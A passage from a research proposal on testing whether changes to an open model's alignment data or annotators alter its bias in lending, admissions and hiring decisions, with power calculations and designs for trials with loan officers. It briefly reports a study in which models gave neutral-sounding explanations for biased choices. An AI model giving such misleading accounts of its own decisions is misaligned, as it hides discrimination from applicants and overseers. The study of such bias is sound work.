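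The calculation assumes well-chosen pairs. Wang and colleagues drew theirs at random, so in about half of them both candidates had the same disability status. Their method would therefore require twice as many pairs, or 50,000. Pairs with large differences in qualifications are also little use for measuring the label's effect, because the model picks the stronger applicant whatever the labels. It would be better to give every version the same closely matched pairs and show each pair twice, with the disability label switched. Since Olmo 3 is open, researchers can also read the probability it gives each answer instead of recording one answer at a time, which removes much of the noise.

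However, 25,000 choices from one training run per version would not be enough. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated a run from the same starting point on the same text. If the disability gap varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, the number of runs needed per version is

$$R = \frac{2.8^2 \times 2 \times 0.04^2}{0.05^2} \approx 10$$

Suppose researchers train two models on identical data in separate runs and test each on 25,000 pairs. An analysis that treats every choice as independent evidence would find a "significant" difference between the models about 55% of the time, when it should do so 5% of the time. Collecting more choices would raise this error rate, because it would measure the two models more precisely without showing how a third run would turn out. A trial of two teaching methods has the same problem if it tests each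 method in only one school, however many pupils the schools have.

The training run is therefore the unit of analysis. Researchers should use all the choices from each run to calculate a single gap, then compare the ten gaps from one version with the ten from another.

Ten runs per version is slightly too few, because the formula leaves out the noise within each run and because a test on so few runs needs a stricter threshold. With 25,000 choices from every run, about 12 runs per version would give 80% power. Spreading a total of 25,000 choices over ten runs would cut the power to about 50%. Five versions with 12 runs each would take 60 training runs, and testing every run on three kinds of decision would take 4.5 million choices. That is close to the roughly 5 million answers Nghiem and colleagues collected for their admissions study.

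The standard deviation of 0.04 is a guess, and the number of runs depends on its square. A standard deviation of 0.02 would require three runs per version, and one of 0.08 would require 40. A pilot with several runs on the original data should come first to estimate it.

Researchers should also name the main comparison in advance. Comparing four altered versions with the original on three decisions makes 12 tests. If nothing transferred and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one came out significant.

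### Choosing tests that resemble decisions

Using an existing bias benchmark would be easier, but benchmark scores may not predict what a model does in practice. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compares artificial tests of gender and occupation with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. It scores bias in three ways. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on the artificial tests by every measure. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance.

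Results also differed among the realistic tasks. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories could still write skewed language exercises. The study covers only seven models and one kind of bias, and none of its tasks involves a decision about a person. But it is a good reason to test loans, admissions and hiring separately instead of assuming that results for one apply to the others.

Adding realistic details to a prompt can also bring back bias that seemed to have gone. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet to screen applicants, and always instructed them not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates,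 interview rates differed by up to 12% between demographic groups. The differences always favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) tested versions of Gemma and Llama on admissions and hiring, and found the opposite racial bias to Karvonen and Marks. In hiring, the models favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. The pattern in admissions was similar, with a 15% gap between Black and White applicants. Two instructions meant to make Gemma fairer increased its bias score in admissions by 45% and 70%. The conflict between the studies could come from differences in the models, the files or the prompts. The proposed experiment should therefore use several prompts for each decision, including some with the published criteria of a real employer,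 lender or college.

Real documents would help too. *HALF* (2025) matches anonymised résumés from a technology job site with vacancies to make 500 pairs, and adds a short phrase such as "Arab female software engineer". Such a phrase is still an explicit label, so for race the experiment should also use names and less direct signs. Karvonen and Marks, for instance, added membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory.

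First names don't indicate disability, so the test files would need other signs, such as a covering letter that mentions a wheelchair or a scholarship for deaf students. The files should cover several conditions, because a model may treat deafness and depression differently. Wang and colleagues stated only whether a candidate reported a disability.

Loans raise a further problem because a lender rarely has to choose between two applicants. If the model answers "approve" or "decline" for one file at a time, the same calculation shows that the experiment needs about 100,000 answers per version when the model approves half of the files, and nearly three times as many when it approves 90%. Reading the model's probabilities directly removes the need for most of these answers.

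### Separating a smaller gap from a weaker response

A version of the model could have a smaller disability gap simply because it responds less to everything in the file. Suppose the original version has a weight of −0.087 on disability and 0.097 on each year of education, the averages for aligned models in the matched comparison by Wang and colleagues. If extra text halved both weights, the disability gap would shrink by about 0.04, which would look like transfer, but a disability would still offset about 0.9 years of education.

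The analysis should therefore report the gap both in log odds and relative to qualifications. If disability content brings the weight on disability to −0.037 and leaves the weight on education at 0.097, the penalty falls from 0.9 to 0.4 years of education. That would be much better evidence that the text changed how the model treats disabled people. The log odds still matter to applicants, whatever causes them to change.

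Multiple-choice answers can also miss differences in what a model writes, as response matching did in the experiment by Demir and colleagues. Each version should therefore write an assessment of the applicant as well as choose an answer. Human judges could rate the assessments without knowing the model version or the applicant's group.

The experiment needs to compare the model's decisions, not just ask the model to explain them. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased choices, so reading the explanations would not reveal the bias.

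Their method for removing bias could serve another purpose here. They found a direction u in a model's activations that separates two groups, and a midpoint b between the groups along it. While the model reads a file, they move its activations h to that midpoint:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

In their tests, this brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5%, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios. In the proposed experiment, researchers could do the same with a disability direction in every version. If the versions then made the same decisions, the added text probably acted through that part of the activations. If their decisions still differed, the text must have changed something else as well.

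### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

A model could reach a gap of zero by ignoring disability altogether, which would be unfair to some applicants. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups.

They wrote 16,000 questions to correct this. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half. In one question, a shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and the model must work out whether the shop could turn away an applicant for wearing a baseball cap or a hijab. One measure is how often the model makes a distinction when it should, and another falls when the model makes distinctions it shouldn't.

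The loan, admissions and hiring files need a similar mixture. In one pair, both applicants could have a year out of work, but only one explains that it was for medical treatment. A model that has learned about accommodation should hold the year less against that applicant. In other pairs, the disability would have no bearing on anything in the file, and the model should ignore it. In some cases the right treatment depends on values as well as facts, so the files should have a separate category for cases where either treatment is acceptable, as Demir and colleagues had for their prompts.

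### Changing the annotators

A companion experiment would keep the text the same and change the annotators. Disabled and non-disabled annotators would compare the same pairs of answers, none of them about loans, admissions or hiring. Researchers would train separate reward models on each group's judgments, use them to train copies of the same language model, and give the copies the same decision tests. Demir and colleagues provide most of the method, but they used one reward model throughout. Ali and colleagues varied the annotators but measured only toxicity and emotional awareness.

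The experiment could find an effect only if the groups disagree. Suppose disabled annotators prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, while other annotators are evenly split. Raising the disabled share of the annotators from 10% to 50% raises the pooled preference from 51% to 55% and widens the gap between the two answers' rewards from 0.04 to 0.20. Using only disabled annotators would widen the gap to 0.41. Developers are unlikely to recruit that way, but it gives the experiment its best chance of finding an effect. A pilot should first identify topics on which the groups disagree.

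People vary within each group, so one reward model per group wouldn't be enough. Researchers should split each pool at random into separate panels and train one reward model for each panel. Differences between panels from the same pool would show how much the results vary by chance. Under the earlier assumptions, each group would need about 12 panels.

The main obstacle is the number of human judgments needed. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, it took about 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of the difference between reward models built on two base models. If every panel judged that many, the experiment would need 2.4 million judgments. Collecting fewer judgments per panel is more realistic, but if the experiment then found no effect, the reason might be that there was too little preference data to change what the base model had learned.

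### Advice to human decision-makers

Even a clear change in a model's advice may not change what happens to an applicant, because a loan officer or admissions reader can overrule it. Evidence on how often people overrule such advice is mixed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with recommendations from a simulated AI that favored some racial groups. They followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, though they would presumably have made some of the same choices anyway.

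Professionals relied on advice much less in an experiment by researchers at the European Commission. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They worked alone, with advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or with advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how their chosen applicants had performed.

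The professionals followed the two models equally often. Even when a model rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but this was enough to reverse their gender bias. They preferred women without advice, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and preferred men with the generic model, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair model did not remove their bias by nationality.

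Trials on live cases are rarer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 children at a US child protection agency, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Staff could see a statistical risk score for some families, chosen at random. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without raising the number of investigations. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but those changes were not statistically significant. Only about 4% of the sample, fewer than 200 children, were Black. A lending trial would also have difficulty detecting effects on any small group unless it deliberately included more of that group's files.

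Some banks have let researchers run similar trials, but none of the three described here varies the model's training data. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. Su's *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (2025) is a registered plan to give randomly chosen loan officers an AI assistant trained on their bank's past lending. AEA RCT Registry's *Addressing Gender Bias in Small Business Lending* describes an experiment in Egypt in which loan officers judge ten applications with no AI, with written advice from ChatGPT, or with the ability to question ChatGPT themselves.

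### A trial that starts from the training data

The obvious experiment would almost certainly fail because it would need about 630,000 decisions in each group to detect an effect. It would give some loan officers advice from the original version of Olmo 3 and others advice from the version with disability content, then compare their approvals of disabled applicants. A change of 0.05 in log odds alters the model's advice on about 1.25% of borderline files. If officers change their own decision in one in five of those cases, approvals change by only 0.25 percentage points.

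A better design uses only files on which the two versions give opposite advice. Officers would be randomly assigned to see advice from one version or the other, and a third group would see none. If switching the advice changed one decision in five, about 100 decisions with each kind of advice would be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in how often officers follow advice about disabled and non-disabled applicants would take about 3,100 decisions. The experiment would actually need more decisions than these estimates, because decisions by the same officer tend to be alike.

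Multiplying the two results gives the effect on people. If new training text changed 1.25% of the advice and officers acted on a fifth of the changes, then for every 100,000 borderline applications, 250 more disabled applicants would get a loan. The calculation assumes that officers respond to advice on the selected files as they would on others.

The way the advice is presented will also matter. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence in the file. It also notes that human review means little unless reviewers have the time, information and authority to correct the system. Experience may not protect against mistakes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both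 had high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

People's reliance on a model can also change after a trial ends, for example if they notice it making more mistakes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, therefore recommends recording how staff interpret and act on the model's advice. Admissions readers could note their own view before they see the advice, and give a reason whenever they change their view.

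### Costs, access and ethical limits

The retraining experiment is probably affordable. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a conversation averages 1,000 tokens and the model sees each one twice, one run of the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 125 hours on one modern AI chip. Sixty runs would take 7,500 chip-hours, or a little over $20,000 at $3 an hour. The 4.5 million tests would need about as much computing as one more run. Writing and checking the new conversations could easily cost more than the training. The annotator experiment would be far more expensive, since even a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000.

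Access is a bigger problem for the other models that lenders and employers use. Outsiders can't repeat a commercial model's alignment training without its data, so only the developer could run the experiment on it. Companies also have legal reasons to avoid looking for bias. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex and age. A company that ran the experiment and found a gap might produce evidence against itself in a similar case.

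The trial with loan officers should use closed files, so that no applicant loses a loan because of an experimental model. The bank also often knows which of these applicants repaid, although only for loans it granted. Real files seldom show whether an applicant is disabled, and researchers shouldn't try to infer it. They could instead add this information to anonymised files and tell the officers afterwards what they had changed.

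A live trial would be defensible only if nobody knew which advice was better and human staff kept the final decision. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, and a lender would probably face similar limits. An independent monitor should be able to stop the trial if one group starts to do worse. The version with less race content should never advise on real applicants, because one prediction is that it would harm some of them.
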